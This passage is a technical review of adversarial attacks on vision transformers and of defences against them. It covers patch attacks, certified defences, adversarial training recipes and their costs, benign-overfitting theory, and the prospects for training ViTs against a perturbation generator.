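*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker choose which patches to change. The attack picks the patches that receive the most attention in the fifth layer of a DeiT, or those with the largest gradients in a ResNet. On 2,500 ImageNet images, changing a single patch reduced accuracy to 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. The larger DeiT-B and ResNet-152 had almost the same accuracy, at 22.12% and 22.64%. Adding a loss on the attention weights to the attack lowered DeiT-B's accuracy to 18.95%. Changing four patches,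 about 2% of the image, reduced every model's accuracy to about 1% or less.

Fu and colleagues then limited how much the attacker could change each value inside the patch. These are the accuracies with one patch:

| Largest change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 32/255 | 45.83% | 35.18% |
| 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| No limit | 6.25% | 24.00% |

DeiT-S does better than ResNet-50 against small changes and worse against large ones. Which model does better also depends on how concentrated the changes are. When the attack could change 0.5% of the pixels, all within one patch, DeiT-S kept 7.89% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 24.00%. When it could scatter the same number of pixels over the whole image, DeiT-S kept 3.57% and ResNet-50 only 0.16%. A claim that one design is more robust is therefore incomplete without both the strength and the concentration of the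 changes.

Training also affects how well a model resists adversarial patches. Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, used techniques developed for convolutional networks to make realistic-looking patches and tested them on four ViTs that detect whether an image shows a person. All four were base-size models with 16-pixel input patches but differed in pre-training. The attack succeeded 40.04% of the time on the most robust model and 99.97% of the time on the least robust.

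### Ordinary occlusion and certified defences

The same global attention helps a ViT when the damage to an image is not adversarial. The experiments in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) removed patches from ImageNet pictures, either at random or from the foreground or background, and DeiTs classified the damaged images more accurately than ResNet-50. A blank patch carries no information, but unlike an adversarial patch, it has no key tuned to draw the other tokens' attention.

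Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) found both effects in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* ViTs were more robust than convolutional networks to naturally corrupted patches and more vulnerable to adversarial ones. Attention largely ignored the corrupted patches, but an attacker could steer it towards an adversarial patch. As a remedy, they divided the scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the rise of 4 in the earlier example would count as 2, and the attacker's token would get a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.95. This smoothing makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because an attacker who can raise the score further can make up for the division.

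A certified defence can rule out some attacks. It classifies many copies of an image, each with only a small part visible, and takes a majority vote. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide and each copy shows a vertical strip 19 pixels wide, with one strip starting at every column and wrapping round at the edge. A patch 16 pixels wide can touch at most 34 of the 224 strips. Each affected strip can move one vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the winner leads by more than 68 votes, no patch of that size can change the result, whatever it contains.

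ViTs suit this defence because they can classify an image from a few visible patches and skip the hidden ones. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports clean accuracy similar to ordinary models, with inference two to five times slower than a ResNet. Earlier versions of the defence were up to a hundred times slower than this one. The guarantee covers adversarial patches up to a chosen size. It does not cover faint noise over the whole image, because that noise would touch every strip.

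### Where in the network does a perturbation grow?

Fu and colleagues plotted DeiT-S's attention maps for an example image. PGD at a budget of 0.003 hardly changed the maps, but one adversarial patch changed them a lot. Faint noise must therefore do much of its damage outside the attention maps.

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) followed such perturbations through the 12 layers of ViT-B. They attacked 500 images, making each image's class token resemble that of an image from another class, and measured the angle between the tokens before and after the attack. The tokens barely changed direction in the first three layers. The angle grew gradually over the next six and sharply in the last three.

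Each transformer layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token separately. The perturbation spread earlier and more strongly in the MLP blocks than in the attention blocks. Islam and colleagues also ranked neurons by their influence on the output. Of the top 2%, 30–40% were important only for the attacked image in the middle layers, and this share peaked at 60–70% in later layers.

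Some of this pattern comes from the attack itself, which is designed to match the final class token, so the largest difference should appear near the end. The study can't establish that every attack grows this way. However, the early role of the MLP blocks fits Lovisotto and colleagues' finding that ordinary gradients mostly bypass the attention weights.

### Newer attacks on attention maps and tokens

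Attackers who want their perturbations to transfer to other models often weaken the attention gradient. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) multiply some of the substitute model's attention weights by random factors and apply the softmax again. They argue that the gradient through the attention maps carries details specific to the substitute, and their change shrinks that gradient. They also blend each token with its versions from earlier attack steps. Together, these changes beat the best earlier method of this type by up to 7.0% on average across 13 transformers and convolutional networks.

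*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines four substitute ViTs and creates variants of each by dropping attention heads, rescaling attention weights or mixing the MLP features. The attack's average success rate against convolutional networks was 15.3% higher than the best baseline's. Perturbations built using a transformer's components can thus work on models that don't have those components.

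*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) describes a generator that learns to disturb the same internal features, namely a ViT's queries, keys, values or output tokens, while staying within a perturbation budget. The method is designed for attack, so it doesn't train the classifier to resist the generator.

Attacks on attention also no longer need a visible patch. Earlier methods directed attention towards one token, but *Corrupting Attention* (2026) presents an attack on transformer-based object detectors that needs no target token and disrupts the encoder's attention with faint L∞ noise. A defence that only looks for suspicious patches would miss it.

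### What would a training opponent have to produce?

A generator with a tanh output and a budget of 8/255 can't produce the most harmful patches. With that budget, attacking one patch still left DeiT-S with 66.83% accuracy. But if the generator produced only patches, the classifier would never train on noise spread over the whole image, so training needs an opponent that produces both patches and full-image noise.

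Changing every value in an image by 8 levels has the same L2 length as changing every value in one of its 196 patches by 112 levels, since 8 × √196 = 112. An L2 budget of that size would allow either kind of change, but the generator might learn only one. Two separate outputs, each with its own limits, would give the trainer more control over which changes the classifier is trained on.

A patch's position may matter less than its content. In Fu and colleagues' tests, DeiT-S had 7.41% accuracy when patches were placed at random and 6.25% when attention guided the placement. A trainer could therefore place patches at random and use the generator only to produce their pixels. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) uses a conditional GAN to generate patches that fool both convolutional networks and ViTs.

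The generator's loss would probably need to change too. A generator trained with the usual cross-entropy loss would, like PGD, tend not to target the attention weights. Adding the pre-softmax attention scores to its objective, as Attention-Fool does, would train it to target them directly.

According to *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024), Guo and colleagues trained ViTs on images containing adversarial patches to keep attention stable. ViTGuard's own method handles both these concentrated attacks and spread-out noise, but it detects attacked images without changing the classifier.

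## How well does ordinary adversarial training work on transformers?

PGD training works on vision transformers, but it is harder to get right than on convolutional networks, and settings that suit ordinary ViT training can make it fail completely. With a good recipe, a base-size ViT reaches about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and about 55% on ImageNet at 4/255, the usual budget for that dataset. To be worth using, a generator would have to beat these results or come close to them with less computation.

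### Getting PGD training to work

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, tested common training choices on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using PGD-10 at 8/255 for 40 epochs. A ViT-B trained from random weights reached only about 30% robust accuracy on its own training images, so it was underfitting. Starting from weights pre-trained on clean ImageNet images raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K (14 million images) gave no further benefit.

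ViTs also needed gradient clipping, which scales down the weight gradient before each update if its L2 norm exceeds 1. Without clipping, the gradients exploded at the start of training, and ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as random guessing. With clipping, they reached 48.33% and 47.26% accuracy under AutoAttack. Removing clipping lowered Swin-B's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than half a point and hardly changed the results for convolutional networks.

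Data augmentation is another common cause of failure. The standard ViT recipe alters training images heavily with methods such as CutMix and MixUp (which blends two images). Adversarial perturbations already make the images harder to classify, and a ViT may fail to learn from images altered in both ways. When Bai and colleagues used the standard recipe for adversarial training on ImageNet, their DeiT-S failed to train. They solved this by gradually increasing the augmentation strength over the first ten epochs, and the model reached 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack.

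Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, dropped the heavy augmentation altogether and kept only random crops, flips and colour changes. They worked mainly with XCiT, a transformer whose attention mixes the channels of the token vectors instead of the tokens themselves. On ImageNet, they added their changes to the small version, XCiT-S12, one at a time:

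| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ViT recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| + smaller perturbations in the first 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| + light augmentation | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| + ten times more weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Light augmentation accounts for more than 9 of the 13 points. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, adds another 3. The first change, a warm-up that raises the perturbation budget from zero to its full size, helped very little here, although it had improved a smaller XCiT by over 4 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

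Mo and colleagues weaken the early attack differently. While PGD computes a perturbation, they block the gradient through randomly chosen attention blocks and remove the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. They phase out both measures over the first 5 to 20 epochs, after which the attack is ordinary PGD. This warm-up raised ViT-B from 49.06% to 50.03% on CIFAR-10. ConViT-S, which had trained badly without the warm-up, gained much more, rising from 30.60% to 48.85%. The warm-up may therefore be most useful for preventing failed runs.

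Mo and colleagues also wrote that ViTs need SGD (plain gradient descent on small batches) instead of the usual AdamW. Their results don't support such a strong claim. For ViT-B, the best SGD result beat the best AdamW result by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.2 points on Imagenette. Debenedetti and colleagues used AdamW throughout their ImageNet recipe.

### Better starting weights and a convolutional stem

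Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that heavy augmentation can be useful after all if the classifier starts from weights already trained on clean ImageNet images. They also replaced the ViT's usual first step, which maps each 16 × 16 patch directly to a token, with a convolutional stem. The stem passes the image through four convolutional layers, each of which halves its width and height. A 224 × 224 pixel image shrinks to 14 × 14 positions, so the transformer still receives 196 tokens. The stem adds only 0.7 million weights to the 22.1 million of a ViT-S.

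Singh and colleagues trained three kinds of network with two steps of APGD at 4/255. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages. Isotropic ConvNeXt has the layout of a ViT, with the same number of tokens in every layer, but it uses convolution in place of attention. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, and each row adds one change to the row above:

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, stem | Isotropic | Isotropic, stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, stem |
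|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 33.5% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| + clean pre-training | 41.6% | 42.2% | 38.9% | 41.8% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 38.5% | 42.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.2% | 45.9% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

For the ViT with a stem, pre-training adds almost 10 points and longer training adds 4, while heavy augmentation adds nothing at 50 epochs. Singh and colleagues argued that ViTs need longer training before heavy augmentation helps. But this comparison doesn't include 300 epochs with light augmentation, so longer training alone might have produced the gain. Mo and colleagues found no benefit from doubling the number of epochs, though they used much smaller datasets.

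The recipes also differ in how much computation they use. Multiplying the rounds per update, one for each attack step and one for the weights, by the number of epochs gives a rough measure of the total, shown here for ImageNet at 4/255:

| Study | Model | Weights | Attack steps | Epochs | Rounds per image | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Swin-B | 88 million | 5 | 10 | 60 | 38.61% |
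| Debenedetti and colleagues | DeiT-S | 22 million | 1 | 110 | 220 | 37.90% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | XCiT-S12 | 26 million | 1 | 110 | 220 | 41.78% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | XCiT-L12 | 104 million | 2 | 110 | 330 | 47.60% |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-S, stem | 23 million | 2 | 300 | 900 | 48.08% |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-B, stem | 87 million | 2 | 250 | 750 | 54.66% |

The ViT-S with a stem had already reached 44.0% after 50 epochs, or 150 rounds, 6 points more than the DeiT-S reached after 220 rounds. The 150 rounds don't include the ViT-S's clean pre-training, which added at least another 100.

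These ImageNet recipes all use far fewer attack steps than PGD-10. When Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T with a stem for 50 epochs, one step gave 46.4% and two gave 47.5%. In the 300-epoch version, a third step added 0.7 points. A stronger attack during training therefore helps a little, but much less than good starting weights.

### Which design is more robust after training?

After adversarial training, transformers are usually at least as robust as the older ResNets. Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S and ResNet-50 were almost equally robust, at 35.50% and 35.51%, once the ResNet used the transformer's activation function. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit with its own ImageNet benchmark, lists ViT-S/16 as 4.3 points more robust than a ResNet-50 of similar size.

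Newer convolutional networks do better. ConvNeXt-T reached 44.44% with the light recipe of Debenedetti and colleagues, ahead of both XCiT-S12 and DeiT-S. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, ConvNeXt-T with a stem beat the corresponding ViT-S by 1.4 points, and the base-size ConvNeXt beat ViT-B by 1.5. They also list other researchers' results, where Swin-B beat ConvNeXt-B, 56.16% to 55.82%. These gaps are small compared with the effect of the recipe, which improved XCiT-S12 by 13 points and the ViT-S with a stem by almost 14. Comparing one design trained with a good recipe to another trained with a poor one could therefore easily give the wrong ranking.

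Attention itself doesn't seem to explain why the ViT trails ConvNeXt-T. Without a stem, ViT-S reached 44.0% and Isotropic ConvNeXt, which has the same layout but no attention, reached 44.2%. With a stem, the ViT was 2 points better. ConvNeXt-T's lead probably comes more from shrinking the image in stages, and perhaps from its somewhat larger size, than from convolution itself.

The ViT was also more robust to types of attack that neither network was trained against. Singh and colleagues trained the models only on L∞ perturbations, then tested the base-size versions on L2 and L1 attacks. At an L2 budget of 2, ViT-B with a stem had 56.3% accuracy and ConvNeXt-B had 49.1%. Under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes, the ViT had 32.1% and ConvNeXt had 23.3%. The researchers still concluded that neither architecture was clearly better.

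CIFAR-10's small images seem to put transformers at a disadvantage. Mo and colleagues measured 49.02% for ResNet-50 and 43.98% for Swin-Ti, a transformer with slightly more weights. On the larger images of Imagenette, Swin-Ti led 71.8% to 61.0%. That gap may be exaggerated, because the transformers used the tuned recipe and the convolutional networks used a default one.

A CIFAR-10 classifier can also start from weights that are already robust. Debenedetti and colleagues fine-tuned a large XCiT that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at 8/255, and it reached 57.58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. Singh and colleagues reached 58.17% in the same way with ConvNeXt-B. Any CIFAR-10 comparison between generator-based and PGD training therefore has to start both from the same weights, since the starting weights can change accuracy by several points.

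### One-step training and dropping patches

Wong and colleagues' randomised FGSM needs only two rounds per update. In *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022) applied it to 19 transformers on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, and found that training could be very unstable. When they repeated one run three times, accuracy occasionally fell to zero. Swin-B, which limits attention to small windows, trained steadily. Larger models were sometimes less robust than smaller ones of the same type. Under PGD-100, CaiT-S36 (68 million weights) kept 52.76% accuracy, compared with 55.41% for CaiT-XXS36 (17 million).

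Wu and colleagues regarded the collapse as catastrophic overfitting. Training became more stable when they randomly dropped some input patches or applied dropout to the output of the attention layers, but either method could lower the final robust accuracy. They therefore chose which tokens to drop based on how much attention each one received.

In every layer of a 12-layer ViT, their method adds up the attention weights that each token receives and drops the 10% of tokens with the lowest totals. By the last layer, about 31% of the tokens are left. A ViT-B's computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens at this image size, so the method saves about 40%. Tokens that receive little attention should also contribute little to the gradient, which is why dropping them shouldn't weaken the attack much. The finished classifier uses all its tokens. For ViT-B, the training times on eight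 A100 graphics cards and the accuracies under PGD-100 were:

| Tokens dropped in training | Hours | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 50.06% | 33.39% |
| Random patches | 55 | 36.81% | 30.01% |
| Tokens with little attention | 56 | 51.11% | 34.78% |

Guided dropping took 65% of the time and slightly improved robustness. Part of its lead over random dropping could come from when the patches were removed, since random dropping removed them before the first layer, when no other token had yet attended to them. Wu and colleagues also tried the Carlini-Wagner attack, two versions of APGD and Square Attack. None of these lowered the 34.78% robust accuracy by more than 0.6 points, so there is no sign that the method merely masks gradients.

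However, the baseline was weak. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B without a stem reached 50.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255 after clean pre-training and 50 epochs of two-step training. Wu and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and scored 15 points lower. Good starting weights may therefore save more computation than dropping tokens does, at least when someone else has already published the weights.

One-step adversarial training doesn't always collapse on a transformer. Debenedetti and colleagues used it for XCiT-S12 and for the medium-size XCiT-M12, which reached 45.24% robust accuracy. It worked less well for the larger XCiT-L12, which reached only 43.78%, but adding a second attack step raised that to 47.60%. The problem was easy to miss because the one-step XCiT-L12 looked slightly more robust than XCiT-M12 under PGD-10 and fell behind only under stronger attacks.

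These experiments used budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Catastrophic overfitting is generally more likely with larger perturbations, so one-step training of a ViT at 8/255 would need especially careful checks.

### Training on billions of images

The largest gains since then have come from scale. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained very large ViTs on ImageNet and on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion web images. To limit computation, they used images of only 84 × 84 pixels for the first 5.12 billion training samples. Their largest model, ViT-g/14, uses patches 14 pixels wide, so it splits an image of this size into 36 patches, compared with 256 for the usual 224 × 224 image. They then trained on 38.4 million samples at 224 × 224 and 6.4 million at 336 × 336.

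*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that ViT-g/14, trained with only two or three attack steps, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%. Debenedetti and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 82.65% for XCiT-L12 after non-adversarial training and 73.76% after adversarial training. Enough data and a large enough model can therefore make up for the usual loss of clean accuracy.

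*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (ICCV 2025) reports 71.54% on ImageNet. This appears to be the highest published figure, though a newer result may have surpassed it. The method adds synthetic images to the training set. During training, the loss sometimes oscillated and the classifier overfitted to its adversarial examples, so the method also includes measures to limit both problems.

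### When is overfitting harmless?

A classifier that fits its training data almost perfectly may do badly on new images. When it still does well, theorists call this benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that this can happen when a simplified ViT is trained against adversarial perturbations.

In their model, each input has M tokens and belongs to one of two classes. One token is the fixed signal vector for the input's class. The two signal vectors are orthogonal and have the same length ‖μ‖. All other tokens are random noise orthogonal to both. The network has a single attention layer with learned query, key and value matrices, followed by a fixed linear layer. An attacker can move every token by an L2 distance of up to τ, and the theory assumes that training always uses the worst such perturbation,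 which PGD and generators can only approximate.

The proof also requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, a fixed number of tokens and token vectors whose length d is much larger than the square of the number of training examples, N. The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Under these conditions, the result depends on the size of τ:

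- If τ is at most about ‖μ‖ / log dₕ, where dₕ is the length of a query or key, attention learns to focus on the signal much as it does in clean training. Benign overfitting then requires N · SNR² to be at least some constant.
- If τ is larger but still below the order of ‖μ‖, the perturbations cancel out what attention would have learned. Every token keeps a weight close to 1/M, and the ViT behaves like a linear model. It needs M times as many training steps and a stronger signal or more data.

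In both cases, the robust training loss falls below any chosen target, and with high probability the robust error on new data is at most

exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

where C is a constant. Setting τ to zero gives the bound on the clean error. If C · d · SNR² is 10, for example, the clean error is at most about 0.005%. With τ at half the length of the signal, the bound on the robust error rises to about 8%.

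Zhang and colleagues also proved that once τ reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%. Some limit must exist because the midpoint between the two signals is only about 0.71‖μ‖ from each, so an attacker with that budget can move both signals there and make the classes indistinguishable. The error bound above can therefore only hold for smaller budgets.

Their experiments with artificial data used 2 to 22 training examples of 16 tokens each. Accuracy on new data rose from low to high roughly where N · SNR² passed a constant, as the theory predicts. They found similar patterns on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with added noise, including with a ViT-B.

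The theory describes a network that fits its perturbed training data almost perfectly, but in practice Mo and colleagues' ViT-B, trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights, correctly classified only about 30% of its perturbed training images. Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that attention still distinguishes between tokens at ordinary ImageNet perturbation budgets. If adversarial training had made the attention weights nearly equal, they would have been a poor guide to which tokens could be dropped.

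## What changes when the generator trains against a vision transformer?

A non-exhaustive search found no published experiment that trains a ViT together with a perturbation generator and then tests it with strong attacks, though one may exist. *Towards Robust Vision Transformers* describes research on ViT robustness as limited and still biased towards convolutional networks. Any prediction about generator-based training of ViTs therefore rests on indirect evidence, much of it from attacks on already trained models or from convolutional classifiers.

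### What the generator has to produce

The objective stays the same, because Wang and Yu's formula requires only the classifier's loss and its derivatives, and both can be computed for a ViT. But the generators in the convolutional studies may have architectures poorly suited to a ViT.

Jiang and colleagues' main generator has a 3 × 3 convolution at each end and three residual blocks in between. If each block contains the usual two 3 × 3 convolutions, the image passes through eight convolutions, and each value of the perturbation depends on a 17 × 17 pixel window. That window spans more than half the width of a CIFAR-10 image, but barely more than one ViT patch in an image 224 pixels wide. At that size, an image-only generator of this design would have to perturb each patch with almost no information about the rest of the image, although a ViT combines information from all patches in its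 first layer.

The patch grid causes another mismatch. A ViT's first layer has a separate weight for every position within a patch, so moving a change by one pixel can alter its effect. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere and, away from the image edges, has no direct way to locate the patch boundaries. Feeding the generator a gradient would help with both problems, because the gradient at each pixel reflects the patch grid and the whole image. Gradient input may therefore matter more for ViTs than it did for convolutional classifiers.

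A transformer could also serve as the generator. *Anti-Reference* (2024) uses one that divides a picture into 8 × 8 patches and outputs noise to protect the picture from image-generating models. The task is different, but the result shows that a ViT can learn to produce perturbations directly in pixels.

It is less clear whether convolutional generators produce the right kind of noise for attacking ViTs. On the one cat picture for which Jiang and colleagues showed perturbations, their two-step generator's noise was much smoother than that of FGSM and PGD. Smooth noise might work well against ViTs, which resist fine noise better than coarse patterns. But one picture is very little evidence, and a generator trained against a ViT could learn to produce a different kind of noise.

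*Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (2022) gives some support for coarser noise. Training ViTs on perturbations that combine patterns at several scales improved accuracy both on ordinary test images and on images unlike the training data. These gains show better generalisation, but they are weak evidence that the ViT would withstand a white-box attack.

### Generators can fool ViTs that don't change

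Despite these mismatches, convolutional generators can learn to fool ViTs that are already trained. The most useful comparison comes from *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, whose attack, dSVA, trains a ResNet generator for one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The targets are two frozen ViT-B/16 models that other researchers had pre-trained without labels: DINO, which learned to give similar outputs for different views of one image, and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden patches.

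The generator learns to make each model's internal features for the perturbed image point away from those for the clean one. The loss gives more weight to patches that receive more attention from the class token. The comparison also includes two older generative attacks, CDA and BIA, and ATT, a gradient attack designed for ViTs that optimises each image separately. The table shows how often each attack fooled four other undefended classifiers at an L∞ budget of 10 brightness levels out of 255:

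| Attack | Trained or computed on | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | MaxViT | PiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | VGG-19 | 69.2% | 16.5% | 14.6% | 9.5% |
| CDA | ResNet-152 | 88.9% | 11.8% | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| CDA | ViT-B/16 | 74.3% | 62.1% | 33.1% | 59.7% |
| BIA | ViT-B/16 | 21.8% | 8.9% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 81.7% | 59.8% | 41.3% | 50.5% |
| ATT | ViT-B/16 | 40.9% | 59.1% | 40.2% | 51.1% |

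CDA's generator rarely fooled the attention-based models Swin-B, MaxViT and PiT-B after training against a convolutional network, but training it against a ViT raised its success rate on Swin-B to 62.1%. This supports training the generator against a transformer instead of reusing one trained against a convolutional network.

The loss matters too. BIA's generator trained against the same ViT as CDA's and performed far worse on every classifier. CDA attacks the model's final output, whereas BIA disturbs features in its middle layers, and a layer that works for a convolutional network may be a poor choice for a ViT. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* also reports that using two targets helps. On Swin-B, dSVA's success rate was 33.1% with DINO alone, 47.4% with MAE alone and 59.8% with both.

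On the three attention models, dSVA performed about as well as ATT, although its generator needs only one forward pass per image. This is encouraging for a shared generator, but all these figures measure transfer to models the generator never trained against. Adversarial training depends instead on how the generator compares with PGD on the generator's own target, so the transfer rates can't show how large the amortisation gap would be.

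### A learning classifier is a harder target

A frozen classifier has the same weaknesses throughout the generator's training, so once the generator finds a pattern that raises the loss, it can keep improving that pattern until training ends. A classifier that trains alongside the generator learns to resist the pattern, so the generator has to keep finding new ones.

*Anti-Reference* found that its transformer generator, when trained against fixed target models, tended to produce simple noise patterns aimed at specific vulnerabilities. The researchers then trained it in phases to make it more adaptable. In joint training, such a narrow pattern could start a cycle in which the classifier learns to resist one pattern, the generator switches to another, and the classifier loses its resistance to the first.

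A robust classifier can be hard to fool even when frozen, as Wang and Yu's PGD-trained classifier was for a new generator. The undefended models in the table above are much easier to fool. A generator could therefore fool the ViT often early in joint training but less often as the ViT becomes more robust, which is when strong attacks would be most useful.

*Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) uses the opposite arrangement, with a fixed attacker and a learning ViT. Each training batch was equally likely to be clean or perturbed, with the PGD perturbations computed on a separate, fixed model. Accuracy against one attack rose from 7.7% to 66%. Such gains can overstate robustness, as Hamm and Mehra found with a fixed attack on MNIST.

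### Keeping the two networks in balance

The convolutional studies kept the generator competitive by giving it extra steps or slowing the classifier. Jiang and colleagues used the two-time-scale rule from GAN training, which gives the two networks different learning rates. They trained the classifier with SGD at an initial rate of 0.1 and the generator with Adam at a rate of 0.001.

These settings probably won't carry over to a ViT, because ViTs often use a different optimiser. An SGD step grows with the gradient, whereas Adam rescales each step and Lion uses only the sign of an averaged gradient. A ratio of learning rates that balances SGD against Adam therefore has a different effect when both networks use Adam.

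The choice of optimiser can matter. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT-B/2, a base-size model with 2-pixel-wide patches, on CIFAR-10. It reached 94.35% clean accuracy with Lion but 75.06% with SGD. For a wide ResNet, the two optimisers performed almost identically. Mo and colleagues had recommended SGD for adversarial training of ViTs, so the best choice seems to depend on the rest of the recipe. The SGD run also took its learning rate from a recipe for wide ResNets, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

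Other parts of the ViT recipe are easier to adapt. Multiplying the generator's tanh output by an ε that grows from zero reproduces the warm-up of the perturbation budget. Gradient clipping limits the classifier's largest updates and might help the generator keep up early in training. But a pre-trained ViT would start far ahead of a generator with random weights. Training the generator against the frozen ViT first could reduce this imbalance, and dSVA's single pass through ImageNet suggests this stage could be short.

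#### Lessons from transformer GANs

ViTGAN and TransGAN, two GANs from 2021, used transformers to generate images. ViTGAN found that the usual GAN regularisers worked badly with attention and made training very unstable. It gave the discriminator overlapping patches and L2 attention, the variant with a finite Lipschitz constant. It also modified spectral normalisation, which limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. TransGAN relied on data augmentation, a modified normalisation method and relative position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions.

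*Image Reconstruction using Enhanced Vision Transformer* (Verma, Kaur and Chau, 2023), a student project at the University of Toronto, states that a ViT generator is unstable when it trains against a convolutional discriminator. It reports no experiment on this, so the claim still needs checking. The claim also concerns the reverse of the likely pairing here, which is a convolutional generator with a transformer classifier.

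Lessons from image synthesis apply only partly, because a classifier's task is more stable than a discriminator's. The discriminator has to separate real images from fakes that keep changing, while the classifier has fixed labels and usually trains on clean images as well. The generator's task is also easier in one respect, since it only has to find a small perturbation rather than reproduce the distribution of real images.

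The generator could still get almost no gradient to learn from if the classifier confidently resists its current perturbations. This problem is common in GANs, where it occurs when the discriminator separates real and fake images too easily. It is harder to notice in generator-based adversarial training than in image synthesis, where the pictures are visibly bad, because the classifier's loss falls as it would if training were succeeding.

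L2 attention and spectral normalisation seem the most promising techniques to borrow, since both limit how quickly the classifier's output can change. But they might improve robustness by themselves, so if only the generator-trained ViT used them, a difference between it and the PGD-trained ViT could come from the architecture and not from the generator.

#### When the ViT's gradients mislead the generator

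Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, connect gradient masking in adversarially trained ViTs to the factors that scale attention scores before the softmax. If scaling spreads the scores too far apart, the gradient through the attention weights almost vanishes. To prevent masking, they use the training data to adjust these factors after adversarial training. They then freeze the model before an attacker gets access to it, so the adjustment can't respond to the attack.

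Gradient masking would probably harm any generator by giving it a poor training signal, and a generator that takes gradients as input would also receive misleading input. The ViT could then lower its training loss by making its attention harder to differentiate instead of becoming robust. PGD training carries the same risk, but PGD computes a new gradient at each step, whereas a generator trained on bad gradients keeps their effects in its weights.

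### Does a generator still save computation?

Jiang and colleagues' timings show how much the saving depends on the number of PGD steps. They state that PGD took ten steps in their CIFAR-100 run, where the epoch times were almost the same as on CIFAR-10. If the CIFAR-10 run also used ten, each step added about 120 seconds to the 107 of an ordinary epoch, which gives the following comparison:

| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Basis |
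|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 227 | Estimated |
| Generator, image only | 294 | Measured |
| PGD, 2 steps | 347 | Estimated |
| PGD, 3 steps | 468 | Estimated |
| Generator, image and gradient | 618 | Measured |
| Generator, two steps | 805 | Measured |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1,311 | Measured |

The gradient-fed generator would take 78% more time than two-step PGD and 32% more than three-step PGD. It took about as long as PGD with 4.2 steps.

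The generator itself probably took between 30% and 63% of this time. Computing one gradient and updating the classifier should take about 227 seconds, which leaves 391 seconds, or 63% of the epoch. But the image-only version, whose generator is nearly the same, took only 187 seconds longer than ordinary training, which suggests a share closer to 30%. The rest of the 391 seconds may come from other overhead, such as updating the two networks separately.

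Recipes for ImageNet ViTs usually take one to three attack steps. The ViT-B/16 in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), for example, trained with two PGD steps at 4/255 and faced a 40-step attack in testing. Let C be the cost of one round through the classifier and G the cost of running and training the generator on the same batch. PGD with k steps costs (k + 1)C, and a gradient-fed generator costs at least 2C + G. The generator is therefore cheaper only if

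G < (k − 1)C

It can never be cheaper than one-step training. To beat two-step PGD, it has to cost less than a single round through the classifier.

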